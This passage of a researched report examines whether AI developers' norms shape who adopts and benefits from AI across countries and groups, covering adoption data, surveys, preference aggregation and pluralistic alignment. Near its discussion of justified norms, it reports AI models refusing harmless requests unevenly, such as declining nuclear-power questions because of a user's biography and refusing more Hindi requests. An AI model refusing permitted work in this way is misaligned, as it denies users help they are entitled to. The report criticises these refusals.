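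General attitudes toward AI may also affect adoption, and they are easy to confuse with a value mismatch. Microsoft cites a 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman in which about 67% of people in the United Arab Emirates trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. An American who worries about jobs or dislikes technology companies may avoid a chatbot without disagreeing with anything it says. But trust doesn't predict use very well. It also averaged 32% in Western Europe, where several countries, including France and Ireland, use AI much more than the United States does.

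### Countries with low-resource languages

In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of language on AI adoption from the effects of wealth and infrastructure. They sorted languages into three groups by how much text is available online, then classified each country by its dominant language. A *low-resource language*, such as Chichewa or Guarani, has little text available for training models.

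In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries where a low-resource language was dominant, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. These countries are also poorer on average, so Misra and colleagues controlled for GDP per person, access to electricity and the internet, and age structure, and gave extra weight to countries that resembled the low-resource ones on these measures. A gap of 2.1 percentage points remained. About 12.1% of people in these countries would be expected to use AI if they had a better-resourced language, compared with the actual 10.0%.

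The study describes this as a shortfall of about 20%, which is the gap divided by the actual share (2.1 / 10.0 = 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 38%). Relative to the expected share, the shortfall is 17% (2.1 / 12.1). The controls account for most of the original 11.4-point gap.

The result is fairly fragile. Misra and colleagues estimated the gap in four ways and got between 1.7 and 2.3 points, but two of the confidence intervals barely included zero. After weighting, the comparison group had an effective sample size of only about 21 countries.

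The labels are also crude. Benin counts as high-resource and neighbouring Burkina Faso as low-resource. The Democratic Republic of the Congo also counts as high-resource, presumably because its official language is French, although many people there mainly speak other languages. Errors like these would tend to make a real difference look smaller, and Misra and colleagues got similar or larger estimates when they classified countries in other ways.

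Even a precise estimate couldn't show that language was the cause, because the regression has no measure of values. If countries with low-resource languages are also further from the models' values, the estimate combines the two:

estimated gap = effect of language + (effect of one unit of value distance × extra distance)

If each unit of value distance lowered use by 1 percentage point, and low-resource countries were 1 unit further away on average, values would account for 1.0 point of the 2.1-point gap and language for 1.1. Local knowledge, digital skills and the price of a subscription could also explain part of the gap, and the study controls for none of them. Misra and colleagues conclude that language independently lowers use, which is plausible because older models handled many languages badly. But their data would look the same if part of the gap came from people in Ethiopia or Cambodia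 finding the advice unsuited to their lives.

### Fast growth in South Korea, Thailand and Japan

Following the same country over time avoids some of this difficulty, because models can get much better at a language within a year, while a population's values change slowly. Microsoft reports that the share of people using AI grew fastest in South Korea, Thailand and Japan between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and cites better support for local languages as a main reason. Some of the starting figures below are calculated from Microsoft's growth rates. Thailand's first-quarter figure comes from a September 2026 report on Microsoft's data by the Thai news agency InfoQuest.

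| | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Points gained | Relative growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 25.9% | 37.1% | 11.2 | 43% |
| Thailand | about 9.1% | 12.4% | 3.3 | 36% |
| Japan | about 16.8% | 22.5% | 5.7 | 34% |
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 70.1% | 10.7 | 18% |
| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% | 5.0 | 19% |
| World | 15.1% | 17.8% | 2.7 | 18% |

Only South Korea's rise is remarkable in both percentage points and relative growth. Japan gained slightly more percentage points than the United States, and Thailand slightly more than the world as a whole. Relative growth in Japan and Thailand looks high partly because adoption there started low. In the second quarter of 2026, Thailand gained 1.0 percentage point, the same as the world average.

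The models' improved Korean very likely contributed to the surge in adoption. On a benchmark based on South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. But Microsoft offers two other explanations. In April 2025, pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, made with ChatGPT, spread across Korean social media and brought in millions of new users. Later that year, the government set up a national AI strategy committee and announced plans to expand AI education.

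The pictures alone can't explain growth that continued for more than a year. South Korea gained 6.4 points in the first quarter of 2026 and another 3.5 in the second. Government policy is harder to rule out as a cause, because the new committee and GPT-5 arrived within about a month of each other.

The language explanation doesn't fit some of the other countries where use grew quickly. Use grew by 25.7% in El Salvador, where most people speak Spanish, and by 27.6% in Belarus and 24.6% in Russia, where most people speak Russian. Misra and colleagues class both as high-resource languages, and models already worked well in both.

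AI use in South Korea rose by 43% in nine months. South Koreans' values can hardly have changed in that time, so it seems unlikely that a clash of values had been keeping many of them away. However, the models' behaviour may have changed along with their grammar. Using Korean levels of politeness properly takes both correct grammar and courtesy, so some of the benefit of better Korean may come from a closer fit with Korean manners. A remaining mismatch could also be holding use below what it would otherwise be, though South Koreans already use AI more than Americans do.

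Researchers could test the language explanation by measuring how much each new model improves in each language, then checking whether use rises most where the improvement is largest. Because this would compare each country with its own past, stable differences in values would cancel out. Countries with similar policies and starting levels would make the best comparisons.

### DeepSeek's spread

If people preferred an assistant whose developer shared their values, the popularity of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, might show where American norms are unwelcome. Microsoft estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. Its use is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, and few people use it in North America or Europe.

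Access and price explain this pattern better than values do. American AI services are restricted in the countries where DeepSeek is strongest, so many people there have few alternatives to it. In Africa, DeepSeek's chatbot is free and requires no credit card, and partners such as the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei have promoted it. In Israel and South Korea, where people have good alternatives, hardly anyone uses it.

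A Cuban student who picks DeepSeek may have no opinion about the norms of Chinese developers, but still has to accept the limits those norms impose, including the refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square crackdown. Such users may have a larger value mismatch with DeepSeek than they would with ChatGPT, but they use it because it is available and free.

Misra and colleagues detected sharp increases in AI use after DeepSeek's launch in January 2025. If many of the added users were people new to AI rather than people switching from another chatbot, the increases give some idea of how many had been held back by cost or availability.

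Evidence on whether values affect which assistant people choose would have to come from places where Chinese and American assistants are equally easy to use and cost the same. If the assistants were also equally capable and users still divided along religious or political lines, the split would be hard to explain by anything other than values.

### What users say about cultural fit

National totals can't show why people use or avoid AI, so it helps to ask them. Cohere, a Canadian company that develops language models, did this in a small survey, which it reported in *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026). Cohere recruited volunteers through social media and research communities and got 81 responses from more than 22 countries.

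Of the respondents, 38% rated AI's understanding of their culture below 5 out of 10. Among those whose main language wasn't English, 89.5% said they switched languages when using AI, usually to English. Of all respondents, 63% said AI had violated their cultural norms at least once.

These percentages are imprecise even as estimates for people like the respondents. With 81 responses, the 95% confidence interval for the 38% figure runs from about 28% to 49%, and the 89.5% figure represents about 60 people. Self-selection is a bigger problem, because people who have had a bad experience with how AI handles their culture are more likely to answer a survey about it. Half of the respondents worked in technology or engineering, and most were fluent in English. Cohere also has a commercial interest in the subject.

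Some of the wording makes the results look stronger than they are. Cohere reports that 67% of respondents expressed "moderate to strong agreement" that AI would further marginalise their culture or reduce it to stereotypes. But the 67% includes respondents who chose 3, the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 5.

The respondents switched languages mainly because they expected better and more accurate answers, which is a matter of the model's language ability. Some of their other complaints concerned local knowledge. A Croatian speaker couldn't find out whether tram 11 was running, though the same kind of question about a Toronto subway line got an answer even when it used the line's nicknames. An Egyptian asked about the average cost of a wedding and got an estimate unrelated to real prices in Egypt.

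Other complaints were more closely related to values. Some respondents said that AI gave Western accounts of historical events, or that its replies in Hindi and Punjabi followed Western social norms and could seem impolite. A user might reasonably distrust an assistant for this even when its facts are correct.

Switching to English reduces the disadvantage for those who can do it, but people who know no English can't, and the survey includes few of them. It is also unclear how common switching is among ordinary users. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) notes that there is little large-scale evidence on which languages people use with the major AI products.

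Cohere also asked which tasks people would like to use AI for but don't because it lacks cultural awareness. The most common answers were creative writing, translation and writing messages to other people. So some people do give cultural fit as a reason for not using AI for certain tasks, although Cohere supplied that reason in the question. The survey can't show how many people avoid AI altogether because of its values, since only 3.7% of the respondents used AI less than once a week.

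Cohere warns of a cycle in which people who get bad answers stop using AI, developers then receive less data from their communities, and the models improve less for them. But this cycle isn't inevitable. Models became much better at Korean while relatively few South Koreans used them, and many more then started using them.

### Parties, religions and communities within a country

Comparing groups within one country removes many of the differences in language, price and availability. Microsoft's data allows comparisons by place but not by belief, because a computer's browsing data doesn't include its owner's party or religion. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* finds a large divide in AI use between urban and rural counties, with an average of 32.9% in metropolitan counties.

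Lower chatbot use in rural America may not mean that American chatbots put conservatives off. Rural Americans are more likely to be conservative and religious, but rural areas also have older populations, slower internet connections and fewer of the office jobs in which people use chatbots most. It would be more useful to compare rural counties with similar ages, jobs and internet speeds but different politics. Even if the more conservative counties used AI less, the people there who don't use it might not be the conservatives.

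Researchers can get around this by surveying individuals about their beliefs, work, use of AI and reasons for avoiding it. The surveys should separate "I have no need for it" and "I don't trust its facts" from "it disapproves of people like me", because only the last is clearly about values. It would also help to ask about particular tasks. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a warning about political bias made people less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. Someone might refuse to discuss abortion with a chatbot but still use it for invoices every day, and asking only whether they use AI would miss the effect of the mismatch.

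Communities that dislike the main assistants can also build their own. They no longer have to train a model from scratch, since a church or a political group can adapt an open-weight model. Microsoft found that open-weight models accounted for 75% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service developers use to connect software to many models, up from about a third at the end of 2025 (조 (2026), in *MS “韓 생성형 AI 사용률 40% 첫 돌파…세계 12위로 상승*). Cost and control probably explain that growth more than values do, but it makes community assistants cheaper to build.

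It is hard to tell how much value mismatch matters from only the number of people who use a community's assistant, because some of them may already have been using other assistants. Suppose that 1,000 members of a Catholic diocese start using an assistant adapted to church teaching. If 950 of them already used ChatGPT and now ask the new assistant about doctrine, the mismatch had made ChatGPT less useful to them for that subject but hadn't kept them from using AI. If instead 600 had never used a chatbot and say they distrusted the secular ones, the mismatch had kept those 600 from benefiting from AI at all.

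Members might also prefer the new assistant because it knows more about canon law. Giving ChatGPT the same church documents would help separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of values. If people still chose the Catholic assistant for advice about a marriage or a dying parent, its values would be the likely reason.

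## Whether developers' norms distribute the benefits unequally

Two groups can use AI equally often and get very different amounts of help from it. If developers' norms are part of the reason, a few companies are deciding, mostly unintentionally, who benefits most from AI. Critics usually call this a harm, but they use that word for several different complaints.

### Three kinds of harm

Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms they describe into five types. Three of them matter most here:

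- A *quality-of-service harm*, or worse service for one group, can mean losing the service, having to put in extra work, or feeling that the system wasn't made for you.
- An *allocative harm* occurs when a system withholds information, opportunities or resources from a historically marginalised group, for example in housing, jobs, credit or health care.
- A *representational harm* occurs when a system reinforces beliefs that place some groups below others, for example by stereotyping or demeaning people or leaving them out.

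Suppose a Nigerian graduate uses an AI assistant to apply for a job. If the assistant writes her a worse cover letter than it writes for others, that is a quality-of-service harm. If the employer's screening software wrongly rejects her, that is an allocative harm. If the assistant responds as though a Nigerian applicant must want unskilled work, that is a representational harm.

Shelby and colleagues cite a study in which speech recognition got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. If an employer uses such software on video applications, the poor service could keep someone from getting a job, even without a clash of values.

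### Worse off, or gaining less

Getting less out of AI than other people do is different from being worse off than with no AI at all. Suppose that three groups each finished ten tasks a day before they had an assistant:

| | Tasks per day with AI | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 16 | +6 |
| Group B | 12 | +2 |
| Group C | 9 | −1 |

Group B gains less than Group A but still benefits, so taking the assistant away would close the gap between them and leave both worse off. Group C would be better off without the assistant, as the weaker businesses in the Kenyan trial apparently would have been. The gap in gains doesn't show whether the assistant helps or harms a group, because it compares groups only with each other and not with how they would do without the assistant.

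People who gain less from a model can still be worse off if they compete with people who gain more. If Groups A and B are freelancers bidding for the same contracts, Group B may lose work even though its own output has risen.

### The argument in four steps

The case that developers' norms distribute the benefits unequally goes like this:

1. Developers' norms shape how models behave.
2. That behaviour fits some groups worse than others.
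3. The poor fit makes models less useful to those groups.
4. The loss falls on people who are already disadvantaged.

Developers can shape what a model does, as DeepSeek's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square crackdown shows. But much of models' general lean toward self-expression values may come from their training text, which developers mostly didn't write. If so, rewriting a company's rules might do little to change it. Developers still choose the training text, so this possibility affects how to fix the lean more than who is responsible for it.

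People within a group disagree with each other, which is a problem for the claim about groups. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites Fischer and Schwartz, who argue that values vary much more within countries than between them, but it also cites work that defends nations as powerful cultural units. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked people in five countries about situations where a custom conflicts with a personal preference, such as removing your shoes at a host's home when you would rather not. Participants agreed with each other least when they judged situations in their own country.

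A model that follows "the culture" will therefore fit many members of that culture badly. Borah and colleagues also found that models favored personal preferences over custom more often in Western and Latin American settings than in Asian and Middle Eastern ones. The woman in Chengdu who wants to leave her parents' business may get less support than a woman in Lisbon would, because the model has adjusted to her country's customs.

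The link from poor fit to usefulness is the weakest. Many tasks don't involve values, and users can correct an assistant or tell it what they want. In the experiment with Indian and American writers, the suggestions removed local detail from the Indians' texts, but there was no sign that Indians saved less time. Differences between languages are also hard to interpret, because *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that changing the language of a question changed both the quality of the answer and the culture it drew on. An automatic judge could usually identify that culture even after all the answers had been translated into English.

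The people whose values differ most from a model's aren't always disadvantaged. Qatar is rich, yet it is far from the models on the cultural map. An unemployed secular graduate in Glasgow may agree with a chatbot about nearly everything. In the 2026 test of invented users, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused requests from white personas more often than requests from other personas.

However, disadvantaged users can find a mismatch harder to work around. A lawyer in Doha can rephrase a question in English, pay for a better model or ask a colleague, while a farmer who relies on one free app in one language may have to accept the first answer. The same mismatch could then harm the farmer more, even if poor people's values were no further from the model's than rich people's.

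### One policy for two groups

A developer with no favourites can still produce very unequal results by giving everyone the same norms. Suppose that advice about marriage can fall anywhere between 0, where only the couple's wishes count, and 1, where the family decides. The ideal is 0 for 80% of users and 1 for the other 20%. Each user's loss is the squared distance between the advice and their ideal, so the average loss from a policy x is

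0.8 × x² + 0.2 × (1 − x)²

This is lowest at x = 0.2. The table compares that policy with two others:

| Policy | Loss per majority user | Loss per minority user | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under the policy with the lowest average loss, each minority user loses 16 times as much as each majority user. The minority makes up a fifth of the users and bears four-fifths of the total loss. A policy of 0.5, halfway between the two groups, would give every user the same loss but raise the average loss by more than half.

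This is an illustration, not an estimate of what any real model costs anyone. It assumes that:

- everyone gets the same policy, and nobody can change it with instructions or switch to another assistant;
- everyone in a group has the same ideal, and the developer knows what it is;
- the same distance costs everyone the same amount, and the cost grows with its square;
- the developer counts all users equally and wants the lowest average loss;
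- the advice affects nobody except the user.

Some of these assumptions matter a lot. If the loss were the distance instead of its square, the best policy would be 0, and the minority would get no compromise.

A real company might also be less fair than a developer that counts users equally. Suppose the developer weights users by revenue, and the people whose ideal is 1 are 80% of users but bring in only 20% of revenue. The policy stays at 0.2, but now 80% of users lose 0.64 each. The average loss per person is 0.52, more than three times what it would be if everyone counted equally. A group can therefore do badly because it is poor, even when it is the majority.

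This model measures losses relative to a perfect assistant, so a user with a loss may still be better off than with no assistant. If perfectly fitting advice were worth 1 to everyone, advice at 0.2 would be worth 0.96 to a majority user and 0.36 to a minority user, so both would gain. If perfectly fitting advice were worth only 0.5, the minority user would be 0.14 worse off than with no advice.

### How raters' choices add up

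Real developers don't calculate each user's loss. They train models partly on raters' choices between pairs of answers, and the raters may belong to groups that the training data doesn't identify. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens to such hidden groups. They define an answer's *Borda count*, named after a voting rule, as

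BC(a) = average over the other answers b of P(a rater prefers a to b)

They proved that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, standard preference learning ranks answers in exactly the order of their Borda counts.

In the two-group model, choosing the policy with the highest Borda count would be even worse for the minority than the policy of 0.2. 80% of raters prefer the lower of any two policies, so the policy at 0 has the highest count, and each minority user loses 1 instead of 0.64. The result would be the same if the minority made up 49% of the raters.

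This happens because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of the students are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose mentioning the grant is worth 100 points to the 20% of students who need it and −1 point to everyone else. Mentioning it would be worth 19.2 points per student on average, but 80% of students would prefer an answer that leaves it out.

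A Borda count isn't always the same as majority rule, however. Imagine that raters compare three answers to someone whose brother wants a loan:

| | Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of raters | Refuse | Lend a little | Lend it all |
| 45% of raters | Lend a little | Lend it all | Refuse |

Refusing has a Borda count of 0.55. Lending a little has a count of 0.725, because 45% of raters prefer it to refusing and all of them prefer it to lending everything. Lending a little therefore wins, even though 55% of raters would rather refuse. Raters can also manipulate the outcome. If that 55% all falsely ranked lending a little last, its count would fall to 0.45 and refusing would win.

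Several limits reduce the theorem's practical effect. It applies to differences that the model can't see, so if a student writes that money is tight, the model can learn in training to treat that conversation differently. If raters disagree only because of random noise, and the noise is of the same kind for every answer, the ranking does match the average benefit. Bhatia and colleagues also found that the answers in most real comparison data differ more in style than in values, so the data may contain few votes on questions like the family loan.

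### Training text or post-training

Comparing a model before and after post-training should show which of the two causes the unequal fit. An early comparison, by Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, used Llama 2 and Mistral models that are now obsolete. The models read transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints about a secret word, and then had to guess the word. Before post-training, the Mistral model guessed about 8% of the words correctly whether the players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Two post-trained versions improved by the following numbers of percentage points:

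| | American English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 29.3 | 20.3 | 15.2 |
| OpenChat | 36.3 | 27.9 | 20.3 |

Speakers of all three dialects gained, but the largest gap between dialects grew from about 1 percentage point to 17.1. Guessing a word has little to do with values, so the gap seems to reflect how well the model understands each dialect. It is also unclear whether post-training created the gap. A model that gets only 8% right has little room to do worse in one dialect than another, so the weakness in Indian English may have existed before post-training and become visible only once the model guessed more words correctly.

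The results on opinions are more relevant. Ryan and colleagues compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerians' than to Americans' before post-training, and 3.5 points closer to Americans' afterward. The models also moved toward American opinion relative to Chinese and Jordanian opinion, but not relative to German or Australian opinion. These shifts are fairly small, and post-training also improved reading comprehension in most of the nine languages tested, although the developers had mainly focused on English.

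In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) make the much stronger claim that training on human feedback has replaced cultural variation in emotional matters with a relentlessly positive "helpful assistant" persona. Their most striking example is Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, which gave the highest possible rating in all 100 runs when asked in English how often it would ideally feel calm and other quietly pleasant emotions.

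A group of 100 people would not answer so uniformly, but Hu and colleagues tested only finished models. Without testing the same models before post-training, they can't tell whether the uniformity came from raters' feedback, the imitation of sample conversations or the original training text.

A newer comparison does include the earlier stages. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models short descriptions of real people from 12 countries and had the models predict their answers to World Values Survey questions. The models included the original Llama 3.1 70B and three successive stages of Tulu 3, an assistant built on it. The table shows the spread of the predictions divided by the spread of real people's answers, so 1 means that the model's answers varied as much as people's did:

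| Stage | Five rich Western countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After imitating sample conversations | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After learning from comparisons | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Final version | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Imitation caused nearly all the loss of variety, and the loss was much larger for countries such as Nigeria, Ethiopia and Indonesia. This contradicts the idea that raters' feedback is the main cause, at least for Tulu 3. Every other post-trained model that Ziaei tested had a similar gap between countries, except for the Qwen models, where it was tiny.

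The original model's score calls for some caution because its answers varied more than people's did. Random errors would add variety for every country and could hide a gap. But errors can't explain everything, because the model's answers were also closer overall to the real distribution than those of any later stage of Tulu 3. All the prompts were in English and none asked for advice, so it is unclear whether a model that treats all Nigerians as alike would give an unusual Nigerian bad advice.

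One possible mechanism is that later training contains little about culture. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) labelled 5.6 million texts and found cultural content in 65% of the web documents, 12% of the prompts for teaching models to follow instructions, 18% of those for preference training and under 1% of those for reasoning. Much of the later material is mathematics and code. The drop is probably exaggerated, because the labelling covered whole web documents but only the prompts in later datasets, and longer texts are more likely to include some cultural content. Training on mathematics also doesn't teach a model secular views on marriage, though it might weaken what the model learned earlier about other views.

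There is good evidence that pretraining text matters too. Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove the difference in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, and even then Qwen-based reward models still differed. Ryan and colleagues found that a reward model ranked countries much as Americans do, but the assistant trained with it kept the rankings of its original model. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.88 between the political stances in training data and those that models express, though this covers only eight policy issues and includes both pretraining and post-training data.

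Neither pretraining text nor post-training is a sufficient explanation alone. Models pick up leanings from pretraining text that later training often fails to remove, and post-training can narrow the range of views and widen the gap between countries. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect across model families and finds it larger in newer models. But the effect of post-training also varies between models. Borah and colleagues found that instruction training moved Llama toward personal preference and Mistral toward local custom.

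The training method matters as well. *PLURAL* (2026) describes models adapted to individual countries. Those trained on comparisons between answers kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries, while those trained to imitate the preferred answers in the same data kept up to 30%. A developer who wants a model to serve different groups therefore has some control over the result, even without new data.

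### Norms worth keeping

A norm that makes an assistant less useful to some people may still be justified. The two-group model assumes that advice affects only the user, but it can affect other people too. When an assistant refuses to help a landlord cheat tenants out of their deposits, the landlord loses but the tenants gain. A norm can also protect users from their own preferences, as when an assistant declines to flatter someone who has behaved badly toward a friend.

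A closer match between a model's values and its users' values isn't always better. One of Ziaei's survey questions was whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, on a scale where 1 means never. GPT-4o and a version of Tulu 3 trained on survey data predicted 1 for every respondent, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. Those predictions misrepresent Kenyan opinion, and a health worker planning a campaign against domestic violence would need the real figure. But an assistant that moved its advice toward the Kenyan average would serve Kenyan husbands at the expense of their wives, many of whom have less power than the men whose views it matched.

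Giving more weight to strong preferences would help the students who need the Pell Grant, but it carries a similar risk. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. For example, a fanatic may care more about punishing unbelievers than anyone else cares about preventing that punishment.

These arguments justify a norm only where it protects someone, and they don't justify applying it unevenly. When Claude 3 Opus declined to answer Alexei's questions about nuclear power, it protected nobody, since anyone who wanted the answers could get them by leaving out the biography. Higher refusal rates for harmless requests in Hindi are hard to defend for the same reason. A developer could remove inequalities like these without giving up any of its safety rules.

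### Whether competition supplies alternatives

If one company's norms suit a group badly, another company could attract that group with norms that suit it better. Models differ enough to offer some choice. In tests by Borah and colleagues, Mistral's model almost always followed local custom, while Llama and GPT models often put personal preferences first. Someone who dislikes one assistant's advice about family duties might well prefer another's.

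The market may be slow to serve small groups, though. Suppose again that 80% of users are in the majority and 20% in the minority, and that companies targeting the same group split its users equally. If one company already serves the majority, a second can get 40% of all users by also targeting the majority, or 20% by targeting the minority. A third would get about 27% from the majority, and a fourth exactly 20%, so the fifth company is the first to do better by serving the minority. If minority users spend half as much as majority users, the ninth is the first to earn more by serving them. Competition is therefore least likely to help people who are both few and poor, who are the people the four-step argument is about. A company that can offer several versions of one model cheaply has a much stronger reason to serve them.

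The available assistants may also be less varied than the number of companies suggests. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* found very similar political stances in different collections of training text. Developers also train their models on the output of other developers' models. In Ryan and colleagues' study, three of the four chat assistants had been trained on comparisons made by GPT-4. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that training on WildChat made models more neutral because its conversations came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. OpenAI's norms can spread this way to models that OpenAI did not build.

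Choosing a local company doesn't guarantee a better fit either, as Sarvam-M's suggestions to Indian writers showed. Hu and colleagues also found that American models' habits of thought were often more typical of East Asians than those of the Chinese models. A small developer also can't rely on copying a method that worked elsewhere. *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure* (2026) tested ways of selecting training data in Arabic, Japanese and Chinese, and found that a selection that improved one model's cultural performance could make another's worse.

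## What pluralistic alignment would change

*Pluralistic alignment* means designing AI models to serve people with differing values instead of fitting models to one averaged set of values. A company that can adapt one model cheaply has good reason to serve groups too small to attract a company of their own. Developers can work toward pluralistic alignment during training or while people use the model. Most tests of these methods measure whether a model's answers move closer to a group's values, not whether the model becomes more useful to that group.

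### Three ways to answer one question

Suppose a user asks whether a widowed father should move in with his adult children. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three forms of pluralism, and each would produce a different kind of reply:

- With *Overton pluralism*, the model presents the range of reasonable views. It might describe living together, living nearby with paid help, and moving to a care home, with the reasons people have for each. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable.
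- With *steerable pluralism*, the model answers from a chosen point of view. If the user writes that the family puts duty to parents above privacy, the model takes that as given and helps plan the move.
- With *distributional pluralism*, the model gives each answer as often as people in some population do. If 50% of them favour living together, 30% paid help and 20% a care home, then about 50 of every 100 users who ask will get the first answer.

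Distributional pluralism suits a researcher who wants to test a survey before paying real respondents. It would help the person with the widowed father little, because the advice they received would depend on chance.

Presenting several views leaves the choice to the user, but somebody still has to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count views with suggestive but inconclusive evidence as reasonable, along with views that large parts of the population hold. They recognise that this can create a false balance between strong and weak positions, and suggest telling the user how much support each one has.

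Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose judging such a reply on two scores. *Coverage* is the share of people's actual views that the reply includes, and *validity* is the share of the reply's views that people hold. If people hold four views and a reply presents five, three of which match, its coverage is 75% and its validity is 60%. A model could raise coverage by listing every view it can generate, but validity would fall.

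Wu and Bodhwani also reviewed 70 works and found 29 that specified both a form of pluralism and a real group of people to compare the model with. Some of these had more than one goal, for a total of 38. Distributional pluralism, which helps an individual user least, was the most common goal with 18, followed by steerable with 16 and Overton with 4.

### When steering helps

The earlier two-group model shows how much each form of pluralistic alignment could help. In that model, the ideal advice about marriage is 0 for 80% of users and 1 for the other 20%. A user's loss is the squared distance between the advice and their ideal, so the single policy with the lowest average loss is 0.2.

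Steering gives each user 0 or 1, depending on which group the system thinks they belong to. Suppose it picks the wrong group for a share *e* of the users in each group. Those users lose 1 and everyone else loses nothing, so the expected loss is

(1 − e) × 0 + e × 1 = e

The single policy has an average loss of 0.16, so steering lowers the average loss if the system is wrong less than 16% of the time. Minority users lose 0.64 each under the single policy, so they gain if the error rate is below 64%. Majority users lose only 0.04 each, so they gain only if it is below 4%. At error rates between 4% and 16%, steering lowers the average loss but makes the majority, four-fifths of users, worse off.

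If its error rate is known, a system can hedge its advice. At an error rate of 10%, a user who seems to belong to the minority has a 69% chance of belonging to it, so the best advice for them is 0.69 instead of 1. The best advice for a user who seems to belong to the majority is 0.03.

| Approach | Loss per majority user | Loss per minority user | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for everyone | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
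| Matching the population's distribution | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Steering with 10% errors | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Hedged steering with 10% errors | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Hedging lowers the average loss further, but majority users still do slightly worse than under the single policy. They do better only if the error rate is below about 6%. Matching the distribution is worse for both groups than giving everyone the same advice.

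A model that presents both views doesn't have to guess which one suits the user. If users can tell which advice suits them, they lose only the time it takes to read the rest. Presenting both is worthwhile only if that loss is below 0.04 for a majority user, which is one reason not to answer every question with a survey of opinion.

### Feedback from more people

Raters' choices shape a model's behaviour, so an obvious remedy for value mismatches is to have a wider range of people rate its answers. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, many on contested topics, and rated the answers from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

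Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a small group chooses a model for everybody. They repeatedly drew 100 people, picked the model those people rated highest, and checked how much the rest of the sample liked it. When only men chose, the chosen model tended to be worse for everyone else. When only white Americans chose, the average rating across the whole American sample tended to go up, but people who weren't white were worse off. An average can hide this kind of loss, as it does in the two-group model.

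No single model suited most people. Even the best single model for the Americans was their favourite only 45% of the time when they compared it with three others, against 25% for a model picked at random.

It's less clear how much of this had to do with values. Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They rated the importance of reflecting their own values at 54 on average, but disagreed widely about it. Refusals lowered ratings, but together with length and formatting they explained only 6% of the variation. All the participants spoke English, and they rated answers of about 50 words, not finished work.

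A broader group of raters can't help if all the answers they choose between express the same values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, a religious rater can only pick the best-written one, so the data will record a preference about style.

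In one survey, 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose between replies to everyday requests. Some replies were written to express traditional, secular, survival or self-expression values. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their replies leaned secular and self-expressive, and the replies matched only 41% of people's preferences. That figure excludes every case where a participant picked a Llama model's default answer, so it may understate how satisfied people are with ordinary replies.

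The researchers told one model to write four replies that represented diverse values, instead of generating the four independently. The share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented reply rose from 30% to 53%. Fine-tuning on the usual replies had barely moved models toward any of the values, but models fine-tuned on the varied replies beat their original versions in roughly 70–90% of comparisons.

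GPT-4o picked the winning replies for both training and the final test. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn a value when the data contains it, but it doesn't show that any user was better served. Zhang and colleagues also used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

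### Protecting the worst-served group

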